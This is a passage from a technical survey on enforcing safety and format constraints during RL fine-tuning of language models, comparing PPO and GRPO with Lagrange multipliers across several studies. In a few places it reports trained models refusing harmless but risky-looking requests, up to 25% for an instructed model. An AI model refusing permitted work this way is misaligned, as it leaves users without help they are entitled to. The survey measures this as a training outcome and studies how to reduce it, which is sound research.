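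*Safe RLHF* (2023) followed in October, and later work on language models usually builds on this version. It separates human judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness and uses them to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. PPO maximizes the expected reward while the multiplier holds the expected cost under a limit. *Safe RLHF* repeated the process over three rounds of fine-tuning.

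*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also read images, describes a similar update in more detail. PPO estimates one advantage for the reward, $A_r$, and another for the cost, $A_c$, and the policy update in effect uses

$$A = \frac{A_r - m A_c}{1 + m}.$$

At $m = 0$ only the reward counts, at $m = 1$ reward and cost count equally, and at $m = 9$ the cost has 90% of the weight. The division limits the size of the update as the multiplier grows. It doesn't change the balance between reward and cost, because it applies equally to every response in the batch.

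### Why GRPO can cancel the multiplier

GRPO divides by a standard deviation that it computes separately for each prompt, and that number changes with the multiplier. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows that this can remove the multiplier altogether. In Han's experiments, a response to a harmful request has a harm score $p$ between 0 and 1 and earns a base reward of $1 - p$. With the penalty $mp$, its total reward is

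$$r_i = 1 - p_i - m p_i = 1 - (1+m)\,p_i.$$

The group's mean reward is $1 - (1+m)\bar p$ and its standard deviation is $(1+m)\,\text{std}(p)$, so

$$A_i = \frac{-(1+m)(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+m)\,\text{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\text{std}(p)}.$$

Four responses with harm scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 get advantages of −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82 whether $m$ is 0 or 100. The multiplier can therefore keep rising while the threshold is exceeded without strengthening the update on harmful requests relative to the update on ordinary ones.

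If the reward also contains something unrelated to the constraint, such as the quality of a lamp description, the cancellation is only partial. Girgis and colleagues analyse this case and call it shared-denominator coupling. Let $S$ be the combined reward, $C_k$ the cost on constraint $k$ and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation of $S$. The group's gradient is $g = D/\sigma$, where $D$ is the gradient before the division and constraint $k$ contributes $-m_k N_k$ to it. Their theorem rests on this derivative:

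$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma} + \frac{D}{\sigma^3}\,\text{Cov}(S, C_k).$$

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against violations of constraint $k$. The second term appears because $\sigma$ also depends on $m_k$. This term contains all of $D$, so it also rescales the reward and every other constraint.

Another of their results lets us calculate the size of this effect. After the division, constraint $k$ has an effective weight of $m_k \sigma_k / \sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its cost within the group. The quality score's weight is its own standard deviation divided by $\sigma$. An example is a group in which quality and two constraints vary independently.

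| | Quality | Constraint A | Constraint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the group | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight before the division | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effective weight | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Effective weight with A's multiplier doubled to 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.22 |

The two constraints have equal multipliers, but A has twice the effective weight because more responses differ on it. Doubling A's multiplier raises its effective weight by only 31% and cuts the other two weights by 35%.

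Within one group, this common factor changes only the length of the update. The distortion comes from adding up the updates from different groups. As the multiplier on constraint A rises, updates from groups with many mixed results on A shrink, while updates from groups whose outputs all meet it keep their full size, so training shifts weight away from the prompts where the policy still breaks the constraint.

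### Standardizing before weighting

The remedy from Girgis and colleagues is to standardize the reward and each cost separately within the group and to apply the multipliers afterwards:

$$A_i = m_R\,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,\frac{C_{k,i} - \bar C_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

GDPO combines its advantages in the same order, but the developer fixes its weights in advance. Girgis and colleagues let the weights change with the violation rates and make them sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the group. They acknowledge that the result no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, because separate standardization changes the weights, as it does in GDPO.

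They first tested the change on a simulated agent with a small neural network. The agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal, which earns a reward of 1. A fifth of the squares are lava, and a battery loses 5% of its charge at every step unless the agent stops to recharge. Entering lava and letting the battery fall below 10% are separate costs, each with a threshold of 1%. Training ran for 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five random seeds.

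When GRPO standardized the combined reward, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards the 1% thresholds, and learning varied less between seeds. In a companion test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 eliminated nearly all lava visits under the combined method. With separate standardization, the weight controlled lava visits gradually, and more agents reached the goal.

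The effective-weight formula explains why such a small weight can have a large effect. If all eight agents in a group reach the goal, or none do, the reward doesn't vary and the agents may differ only in lava visits. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns a weight of 0.01 into an effective weight of 1.

Girgis and colleagues count the near-zero violation rates as a fault, because the agent gave up reward that the thresholds would have allowed it to collect. A developer with a hard constraint might see it the other way round. With separate standardization the multipliers do what the thresholds ask, and a threshold of 1% asks for no more than that. (The same paper also compares the method with PPO-Lagrangian in driving and mathematics, with mixed results.)

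### What a biased scorer does to a threshold

The multiplier update compares the measured violation rate with the threshold, so the measurement has to be right on average. A word counter meets this requirement, but models that score harm or style often don't. Developers usually select these models for ranking responses correctly, and a model can do that even if all its scores are too high.

Han works out where the multiplier ends up. Let $h$ be the true violation rate, $b$ the scorer's average error, so that it reports $h + b$, and $d$ the threshold. If the multiplier has an upper limit, it can come to rest in three states:

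- It settles between zero and the limit, and the true rate is $d - b$.
- It stays at zero, because the true rate is already at or below $d - b$.
- It sticks at the upper limit, because the true rate remains at or above $d - b$.

With $b = 0$, the first state is the one the developer wanted. If the scorer overstates the violation rate by 8 percentage points, a 10% threshold becomes a 2% threshold. If it overstates the rate by 16 points, the threshold becomes −6%, which no policy can reach, so the penalty rises to its limit and that limit determines the outcome. This analysis concerns only the multiplier update, so it also applies to PPO-Lagrangian.

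Errors this large do occur. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments with scores from the Safe RLHF cost model on the same responses to 450 test prompts, some harmful and others harmless but containing alarming words. People judged that the responding model had correctly answered or refused in 89% of cases, but the cost model's scores put the figure at 7%, largely because the cost model reacted to individual words.

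Han tested the theory by training Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that reads text and images. The training set had 120 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look risky. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, not trained for this task, supplied the scores. Han set thresholds of 10% each for harmful assistance and for refusing harmless requests, and trained for 80 steps with four responses per prompt. An independent language model then judged the trained models on 1,037 held-out prompts from four public benchmarks, all designed to elicit harmful help through text, images or both.

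The scorer gave a refusal rate of 18% on harmless requests, while the labelled rate was 2%. As predicted, the refusal multiplier kept climbing, reaching about 2.8 in one run. This pushed the model away from refusing any request, which made the harm threshold harder to meet.

Han corrected the scores with a calibration map fitted to a few hundred labelled responses from training. The map is a function that adjusts the scores' level but never reverses their order, and it reduced the average error to about one percentage point. Only the penalty and the multiplier update use the corrected scores. The base reward uses the original ones because the map gives many slightly different responses the same score, which would erase differences that GRPO needs.

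Harmful responses on the held-out prompts, averaged over three training runs, were as follows. The untrained model's rate was 17.1%.

| How GRPO combined reward and penalty | No thresholds | Thresholds, original scores | Thresholds, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardize | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Standardize each, then add | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Add, without dividing by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

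The first row shows the cancellation. The harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than without thresholds. In the other two rows, the thresholds had little effect until Han calibrated the scores. The drop from 8.9% to 4.8% occurred in all three runs.

Refusals of harmless requests increased somewhat. On 100 held-out queries that only look risky, the refusal rate was 1.3% under standard GRPO, 2.7% with the original scores and 4.0% with calibrated ones. On a broader pool of 400 harmless queries, it stayed at 2% or less. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, almost as low as with the best trained model, but the instructed model refused 25% of the risky-looking queries.

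To confirm that the average level of the scores was responsible, Han distorted another scorer's scores without changing their order. Inflating them drove both multipliers to their upper limit of 10 in every run. Deflating them returned the multipliers to zero, and harm ended at about 12%, no better than without thresholds.

A larger multiplier also makes the whole update larger, so part of the gain might come from faster learning. One run with a fixed harm multiplier of 2 is evidence against this, since it gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the adaptive multiplier with calibrated scores. The absolute rates may be slightly low, because a person who labelled 200 of the responses found 11.2% harmful after reweighting, compared with the judge's 9.9%. Han didn't train with PPO, so the experiment tests repairs to GRPO and can't show which algorithm enforces a threshold better.

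### A budget for length

Thresholds also work for quantities such as length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained models to solve mathematics problems within an average budget of $B$ tokens. The Lagrangian suggests subtracting

$$m\,\frac{L - B}{B}$$

from the reward of a response with $L$ tokens. This linear cost turned out to be unstable. It is negative for responses under the budget, so as long as $m$ is above zero, a response of 100 tokens scores better than an equally correct one of 1,000, even with a budget of 1,500. Early in training the responses collapsed to extremely short, useless outputs, and accuracy dropped sharply.

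GRPO probably made the problem worse. Liu, Zhao and colleagues standardize the combined reward. As a result, when every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest gets a large advantage no matter how small the multiplier is.

They fixed the collapse by penalizing only the excess, $\max\{(L-B)/B,\, 0\}$, so all responses within the budget have zero penalty. The multiplier update still uses the plain average length. They also cap the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum response length in training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. With a larger multiplier, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score lower than a wrong answer within the budget.

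With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the clipped cost led to 48.3% accuracy and an average of 2,119 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.4% and 3,281 tokens for the linear cost. Both averages exceed the budget because Liu, Zhao and colleagues enforced it only on the training problems and allowed much longer responses in testing. With a budget of 2,000, the trained model averaged 1,556 tokens on one benchmark and 3,976 on a harder one. They wanted this flexibility because hard problems need longer responses. It would not suit the shop, whose limit of 20 words applies to every description. If half its descriptions had 10 words and half had 30, the average would be 20, but half would break the limit.

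### How hard a threshold can be

For a limit on each response, the cost should be 1 whenever a response exceeds 20 words, so that the threshold caps the share of overlong descriptions. The threshold still allows some overlong descriptions, and if breaking the rule raises the quality score, the policy has an incentive to use that allowance, as the agents in the gridworld did.

When a cost model gives continuous scores, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Safe RLHF requires the average cost to be at most zero, with harmful responses scoring above zero and harmless ones below. Nine responses that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint even though the response that scores +8 is seriously harmful.

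A threshold of zero doesn't solve the problem, because the violation rate can't fall below zero and so the multiplier never decreases. It rises with each violation until it reaches its upper limit, and training then continues with what is effectively a fixed penalty.

The developer could also replace the four thresholds with a single one on the share of descriptions that break at least one constraint, which is the share the shop can't use. The cost is then 1 minus the all-pass reward, so it has the same weakness of not varying within a group where every response breaks a constraint.

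Several successors to Safe RLHF are intended to improve on it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists some of them. Three approaches are relevant here.

**A fixed penalty with a bound.** Pandit and colleagues drop the multiplier update. They choose a constant penalty $m$ and apply it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for this objective, $\pi^*$ the best policy that respects the threshold, $J$ the expected reward and $q$ the average cost. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty,

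$$J(\hat\pi) - m\,\max\{q(\hat\pi) - d,\, 0\} \;\ge\; J(\pi^*).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the excess is therefore at most $R_{\max}/m$. (Their theorem gives the same bound for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but the argument here gives it only with a penalty twice as large.) The shop would need a penalty of 100 to keep the violation rate for the lamp descriptions within one percentage point of its threshold.

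The bound holds only if training finds the best policy, and Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate penalty by experiment. They state that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. In tests with PPO on 120 manipulative prompts, their model gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98, according to their own cost model. But they replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

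*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. The algorithm first trains a model under a constraint that limits the average cost plus a margin for sampling error. It then runs the model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the threshold is then at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

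The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and that the cost model's scores are correct. With $\delta = 0.1$, none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model. This fits the guarantee, but a true failure rate of almost 10% could also produce this result. Every candidate passed, so these trials never used the option of returning no model.

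This approach suits constraints that a script can check, because testing takes little effort. If 299 fresh descriptions contain no violation, an exact calculation for yes-or-no results would let the shop be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. The *t*-test that Chittepu and colleagues use is unsuitable here because it relies on the spread of the sample, which is zero if no response breaks the constraint. Ten clean responses would then be enough to certify a violation rate of zero.

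**Compliance throughout training.** Multiplier methods can exceed the threshold many times before they settle. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, want every policy that runs during training to respect it. In the notation used here, they maximize

$$J(\theta) + \mu \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\bigl(d_k - q_k(\theta)\bigr).$$

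The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a violation rate approaches its threshold. Its gradient contains the factor $\mu/(d_k - q_k)$, so the push away from the threshold is ten times as strong at a distance of 0.001 as at 0.01. The algorithm also limits each step so that it uses up at most half of the remaining distance.

The guarantee again concerns averages, and it holds with high probability. It requires a starting policy that already meets every threshold, which rules out most models that need this training. The number of responses needed also grows with the cube of the number of trainable parameters. In their language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model and simulated the human judgements.

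All their policies stayed within the threshold, while a comparable multiplier method exceeded it in 43.5% of its iterations. However, their final helpfulness score was lower, at 2.74 against 2.94, from a starting point of 2.39. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if people see the model's outputs during training. The shop has little reason to accept it, because a lamp description that fails its check in training never reaches a customer.

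## Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO on the same constraints

In theory, PPO performs worse when its critic is wrong, and GRPO performs worse when normalization distorts the weights of the constraints. Five studies have trained both algorithms on the same constraints, and their results give some idea of how much these weaknesses matter in practice.

PPO and GRPO are hard to compare fairly. PPO may perform poorly only because its critic was badly trained, and GRPO learns from more responses than PPO if both see the same number of prompts. Two runs of the same algorithm can also produce noticeably different results by chance.

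### Short answers to mathematics problems

Girgis and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Unusually, they rewarded brevity and treated correctness as a constraint. Without that constraint, a model could earn a high reward with a very short wrong answer. Two further constraints required a particular format and an integer answer.

They compared PPO-Lagrangian with Constrained GRPO, their version of GRPO with Lagrange multipliers and separate standardization. They used both methods to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes for four passes through the training problems. The thresholds allowed 1% of responses to break the format constraint and 1% to break the integer constraint. They also required 75% of answers to be correct for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90% for the 3-billion model and 95% for the 7-billion model.

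| Model | Method | Format | Integer | Correct | Average tokens | All three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO-Lagrangian | 88.6% | 93.5% | 60.4% | 347 | 43–60% |
| 1.5B | Constrained GRPO | 95.3% | 96.6% | 71.2% | 293 | 63–71% |
| 3B | PPO-Lagrangian | 75.9% | 86.7% | 64.2% | 753 | 27–64% |
| 3B | Constrained GRPO | 98.7% | 99.4% | 80.2% | 350 | 78–80% |
| 7B | PPO-Lagrangian | 98.0% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 328 | 87–89% |
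| 7B | Constrained GRPO | 98.9% | 99.6% | 88.7% | 257 | 87–89% |

The last column gives the range in which the hard success rate must lie, given the three separate rates. At 1.5B and 3B the ranges don't overlap, so Constrained GRPO had the higher hard success rate regardless of how the failures were distributed. At 7B the two methods did equally well on the constraints, but Constrained GRPO did better on the objective, which was to keep responses short, because its responses were 22% shorter.

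GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.2 points at 7B and 1.8 points at 1.5B. The 0.4-point difference in correctness at 7B is therefore within sampling error, while the 10.8-point difference at 1.5B is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. The larger difference could still reflect an unlucky training run, because there is only one result per method and size.

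### Why PPO did so badly at 3B

Several details suggest that the 3B result comes from a faulty run or poor settings rather than PPO itself. The 3B model followed the format less often than the 1.5B model trained with the same algorithm, while the 7B model didn't have this problem. Girgis and colleagues also write that every model met its thresholds on the training problems and that performance shifted only slightly on the test problems, which is inconsistent with a fall in format compliance from 99% to 75.9%. A new word problem also shouldn't make the format harder to follow.

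Response length may help explain the lower scores. At 753 tokens, the 3B responses were more than twice as long as any others in the table. If many of them reached the length limit before completing the required format, they would have failed on format, integer and correctness at once. If every correct response also had the right format, PPO's model was correct in 85% of its well-formatted responses (0.642/0.759), compared with 81% for Constrained GRPO (0.802/0.987). The format failures would then explain PPO's whole deficit in correctness.

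The critic's settings might explain the length. Girgis and colleagues don't list them for this experiment, but in a driving experiment, PPO discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per token. With that setting, a penalty at the end of a 300-token response counts for only 5% of its full value at the first token, and one at the end of a 750-token response for 0.05%. The longer a failing response ran, the smaller its penalty would be at the first token. This is speculation, but rerunning the 3B model without a discount would be an easy test.

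The 1.5B result is better evidence for Constrained GRPO because nothing about that PPO run looks broken. However, both methods used the same learning rate, which may not suit both equally well.

The comparison also depends on the version of GRPO. When Girgis and colleagues standardized the combined reward instead of its parts, correctness was 64.0%, 75.1% and 73.1% for the three model sizes. At 7B, this version scored 16 points below PPO-Lagrangian, with responses of only 120 tokens. GDPO, which standardizes each part but keeps the reward weights fixed, reached 76.8% at 7B, also with very short responses. The 7B results therefore differ more between versions of GRPO than between PPO and the best version.

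### Driving under safety constraints

The same paper tests the algorithms on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. The model is Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which reads images and writes a car's planned path as text. Three constraints require the plan to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and follow the direction of traffic, each in at least 99% of scenes. The reward covers progress, comfort, lane keeping and distance from a possible collision.

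Girgis and colleagues used a second 3B model as the critic, with a separate output for the reward and for each cost, and trained it for 200 steps before they began updating the policy. GRPO used groups of 16. Both methods made two passes through about 11,000 scenes, and each run took nearly 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They don't report repeated runs.

The benchmark's overall score for a scene is a weighted average of the quality measures multiplied by four pass-or-fail terms: the three constraints and obedience to traffic lights. Failing any of the four makes the scene's score zero. The first test stage has 450 real scenes, and the second has 5,462 synthetic ones that often start the car in a bad position.

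| Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| PPO on the overall score | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Constrained GRPO leads by 0.037 in the first stage, but this is suggestive at most because the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.02 with 450 scenes. PPO-Lagrangian leads by a smaller margin in the second stage, which uses many more scenes.

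Neither method did better on every constraint. PPO-Lagrangian's plans caused collisions in 1.4% of the real scenes, compared with 4.3% for Constrained GRPO, but left the drivable area in 10.9%, compared with 7.2%. They also made less progress along the route. The second stage shows the same pattern. A developer who cares most about collisions would choose the PPO model, even though its overall score on real scenes is lower. Neither method kept all three violation rates below 1% in either stage.

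Training directly on the overall score with either PPO or GRPO lowered that score below the starting model's. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the score being a product, which removes the learning signal whenever a plan breaks any constraint. The all-pass reward, which does not include a quality score, has the same weakness.

The component scores suggest that GRPO also taught the model to drive further, but not more safely. In the first stage, GRPO raised the progress score from 0.836 to 0.944, while the share of scenes without a collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. The test scenes are harder than the training scenes, and in an easy training scene all 16 plans may pass every safety check. The plans then differ only in quality, and GRPO scales up even small differences. PPO doesn't rescale each prompt's rewards, and its progress score rose only to 0.862.

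In the first stage, replacing the overall score with Lagrange multipliers improved PPO by 0.148 and GRPO by 0.162. Each gain is about four times the difference between the two constrained methods.

### Calling tools in the user's language

Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct not to translate users' words when filling in function arguments. For example, if a Spanish-speaking customer asks an ordering system to add "pan sin gluten", the model might call the right function but enter "gluten-free bread", and a system that requires the customer's own words would reject the call. The team translated part of the Berkeley Function Calling benchmark and trained the model only on Spanish requests.

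The reward is negative if the model fails to call a function or calls the wrong one, and slightly positive if it calls the right one but omits arguments. If the structure is right, the reward is the average of the language scores that another language model gives the arguments. The two reported measures are language consistency, the share of requests whose text arguments are in the right language, and function-call match, the share whose whole call agrees with the reference. Function-call match is close to a hard success rate, although it accepts differently worded arguments with the same meaning.

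In the main comparison, GRPO reached 81.2% consistency and 66.9% function-call match, compared with 72.6% and 58.4% for PPO. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the difference to how advantages were normalized. PPO normalized them across a batch of unrelated prompts, while GRPO compared alternative arguments for the same request, which they argue works better when rewards depend on a few tokens.

Their experiment can't confirm this, because GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt and PPO sampled one. GRPO might have done better simply because it trained on more responses to each prompt. To separate the two explanations, they would have to sample eight responses per prompt for PPO too, or normalize PPO's advantages within each prompt. Batch normalization also preserves the relative sizes of the advantages, so it doesn't obviously disadvantage the few decisive tokens.

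Chauhan and colleagues also tripled the reward on the tokens of argument values. GRPO's consistency rose from 74.0% to 77.7%, while PPO's fell from 71.1% to 50.8% and its function-call match fell from 45.4% to 25.9%. These results seem to support their account, but changing the reward on individual tokens also changes what PPO's critic has to predict. A critic that failed to adjust would explain PPO's drop equally well, and they don't describe how they trained it.

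The main figures also conflict with others in the paper for the same comparison. Elsewhere, GRPO with the same reward and model size scores 74.0% on consistency and 55.3% on function-call match. An appendix lists these scores beside the same PPO result of 72.6% and 58.4%, which puts PPO ahead by 3.1 points on function-call match. In the token experiment, GRPO leads by 9.9 points in the runs without extra weight.

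Results are more consistent in a separate set of runs with a fixed number of epochs. These runs used two test sets, one of which shares few functions with the training data, and started both with and without supervised fine-tuning (training on correct examples). GRPO led in all four cases, by 1.7 to 7.8 points on consistency and by 3.1 to 4.9 on function-call match. The published percentages fit test sets of about 235 and 370 requests, for which the standard error of a difference is around four points, so no single case is conclusive. The unequal number of responses also affects all four.

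When training stopped mattered more than which algorithm was used. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 40.4% function-call match on the first test set after a fixed number of epochs. It reached 67.4% when Chauhan and colleagues instead selected the checkpoint that did best on validation data, slightly above the higher of the two GRPO figures.

### JSON on a single graphics card

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON objects with fields for ingredients, steps and nutritional information. The reward is a weighted sum that gives the most weight to valid JSON and the presence of all required keys, and less to formatting, agreement with a reference answer and length. They trained for 250 steps using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added parameters. The scores are averages over three runs.

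| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct structure | 89.1% ± 0.6 | 89.7% ± 0.5 |
| Valid JSON | 91.5% ± 0.5 | 92.1% ± 0.4 |
| Peak memory | 22.8 GB | 14.2 GB |
| Samples per minute | 26 | 42 |
| Training time | 18.5 hours | 11.2 hours |

With three runs each, the accuracies of PPO and GRPO are too close to show which is better. Both did much better than supervised fine-tuning, which produced the correct structure 65.4% of the time, but remained well below constrained decoding at 99.8%.

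GRPO used 8.6 GB less memory than PPO, mainly because it doesn't need a critic. A critic with four billion parameters takes up 8 GB at two bytes per parameter. On a 24 GB card, this saving raised the largest possible batch from 4 with PPO to 12 with GRPO.

Hu and Wu's figures suggest that GRPO trained in less time because it processed samples faster, although they also credit it with better data efficiency. GRPO ran for 11.2 hours at 42 samples per minute, which is about 28,200 samples, and PPO ran for 18.5 hours at 26 per minute, which is about 28,900. If the rates were constant, both algorithms needed almost the same number of samples.

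The PPO baseline is in some doubt. The description of the experiments has PPO using LoRA on the same hardware, but the limitations section lists PPO with LoRA among the missing baselines because a stable version was too complex to build. These statements can't both be true of the same experiment. Until someone resolves this, the study is good evidence of how much extra memory a critic needs, but weak evidence that the two algorithms are equally accurate.

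### A caregiver that must not do harm

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a caregiver talking with people with dementia, simulated by a second language model. The caregiver has a task, such as getting the patient to take medicine, and the patient is confused about something, such as the time of day. A conversation breaks the safety constraint if, for instance, the caregiver agrees that the patient should take a second dose. No script can check this, so a language model acts as the verifier.

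All methods trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 scenarios, with three random seeds. They used the same total number of conversations, so GRPO did not have the advantage it had in the tool-use study. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged 2,000 test conversations per method and seed, in 200 scenarios not used in training.

| Method | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.57 | 14.1% |
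| PPO | 0.61 | 12.3% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

GRPO did better than PPO on quality, but their violation rates were nearly the same. If all 6,000 test conversations were independent, the standard error of the difference in violation rates would be about 0.6 points. Ten conversations share each scenario, so the true standard error is larger, and the 0.8-point difference is weak evidence that either method violates the constraints less often. Song and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds.

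PPO may have been at a disadvantage in other ways. Its critic, a small network on top of the policy, started from random weights and was trained alongside the policy. If the batch size of 256 is measured in conversations, the critic had only about 39 batches to become useful. The KL penalty was also half as strong for PPO as for GRPO, and only PPO received a bonus for varied output.

The reward helps explain why neither algorithm reduced violations much. Both PPO and GRPO were trained on the sum of all the scores, minus 5 for a violation. The three judged scores alone can total 20, so a harmful conversation that achieves its goal can easily earn more than a harmless one that doesn't.

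Song and colleagues' method, T²-GRPO, makes this trade impossible. It sets the advantage of any violating conversation to −16, while a safe one can't receive less than −5. Unlike an ordinary GRPO advantage, this penalty remains even if every conversation in the group breaks the constraint. Adding the rule to GDPO without the method's other changes cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8%, although caregiving quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72. PPO could use such a rule too, but Song and colleagues didn't try it, so the gap between 12.3% and 2.1% is weak evidence about the effect of critics.

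### Countdown, and a PPO method that learns its verifier

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle with a constraint that a script can check exactly. Given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* to study how reasoning develops during training. A correct solution counted for 90% of the reward, and placing the reasoning and the answer between the required tags counted for 10%. They trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B for 250 steps and used PPO for their main experiments.

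GRPO and PPO scored almost the same, at 0.5747 and 0.5665. A test would need roughly 29,000 puzzles to distinguish accuracies this close with reasonable confidence, and even that wouldn't account for variation between training runs. The model's accuracy was near zero at the start, so PPO evidently learned despite a reward that was sparse at first.

*GAPO* (2025), short for generative adversarial policy optimization, extends PPO to handle detailed prompt constraints that are hard to write as code. A separate model learns to score how well a response fits the prompt, and PPO trains the policy on that score. The two models train in turns, and as the policy improves, the violations in its outputs become subtler and harder for the scorer to detect.

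The scorer supplies the reward but doesn't replace the critic. GAPO did better than standard PPO in its tests, but these had no GRPO baseline, so it is unclear whether a group average would have worked as well as the critic with the same scorer. A learned scorer also makes errors that a script would avoid when checking for a word limit or a forbidden phrase.

### Margins and fairness of the comparisons

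Only the JSON and caregiver studies report repeated runs, and in both, PPO and GRPO differed by less than one percentage point in constraint satisfaction. The larger differences come from comparisons that either did not document PPO's critic or gave GRPO more responses to learn from.

| Comparison | Leader and margin | Equally tuned? | Repeated over seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | GRPO by 10.8 points on correctness | Shared learning rate; critic settings not given | No repeats reported |
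| GSM8K, 3B | GRPO by 16.0 points on correctness and 22.8 on format | As above, and the PPO run looks faulty | No repeats reported |
| GSM8K, 7B | PPO by 0.4 points on correctness; GRPO's responses 22% shorter | Shared learning rate; critic settings not given | No repeats reported |
| Driving, real scenes | GRPO by 0.037 | Critic documented and trained in advance; no tuning search reported | No repeats reported |
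| Driving, synthetic scenes | PPO by 0.020 | As above | No repeats reported |
| Tool use, main comparison | GRPO by 8.6 points on language and 8.5 on function-call match; other figures in the paper conflict | No: eight responses per prompt for GRPO, one for PPO | No repeats reported |
| Recipes in JSON | GRPO by 0.6 points on structure, with 38% less memory | Unclear: the paper contradicts itself about the PPO baseline | Three runs |
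| Caregiver | GRPO by 0.8 points on violations and 0.06 on quality | Equal number of conversations; different KL penalties and an untrained critic | Three seeds, spread not given |
| Countdown | GRPO by 0.8 points | Unclear; PPO was the main method | One score for each |

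## Ablation experiments on rewards and normalization in GRPO

An ablation experiment changes only one part of a training method, so that a difference in results can be attributed to that part. The experiments here don't include PPO. They test whether the faults identified through mathematical analysis of GRPO's rewards and normalization greatly reduce compliance in practice, and whether fixing them helps.

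### A learning signal for groups that score alike

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. Scripts checked every constraint, and the reward was the fraction met. Each run made one pass through the prompts, with either four or eight responses per group. The full method, MDP-GRPO, makes three changes to GRPO, and the researchers also tested each change separately.

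One change is to sample the responses in a group at different temperatures, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 for a group of four. Low temperatures produce text close to the model's most likely answer and high ones produce more varied text, so the responses are less likely to all get the same reward. But responses sampled at 0.1 aren't typical of the policy, so the group mean no longer estimates the policy's average reward.

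Another change adds a second advantage with a fixed anchor. For a response that meets a fraction $r_i$ of $K$ constraints, it is

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{K}\,(r_i - 0.5).$$

This compares the response's score with the expected score of a hypothetical model that meets each constraint half the time. It doesn't depend on the other responses, so it doesn't vanish when they all score the same. Apart from scaling, it is the advantage PPO would compute with a critic that always predicts 0.5.

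Finally, both advantages pass through a function that levels off at −2 and 1.25, which caps the influence of any single response. Near zero, the function weights a negative advantage 1.6 times as heavily as a positive one. The final advantage is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on GRPO's advantage and 20% on the anchor's.

If every lamp description in a group contains "cheap" but is otherwise correct, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. With the anchor, each gets 0.17 (in a perfect group, each would get 0.23), so the update makes these unusable descriptions more likely. Over many groups, a fixed baseline still favours better responses, as an inaccurate critic does, but it adds this kind of noise.

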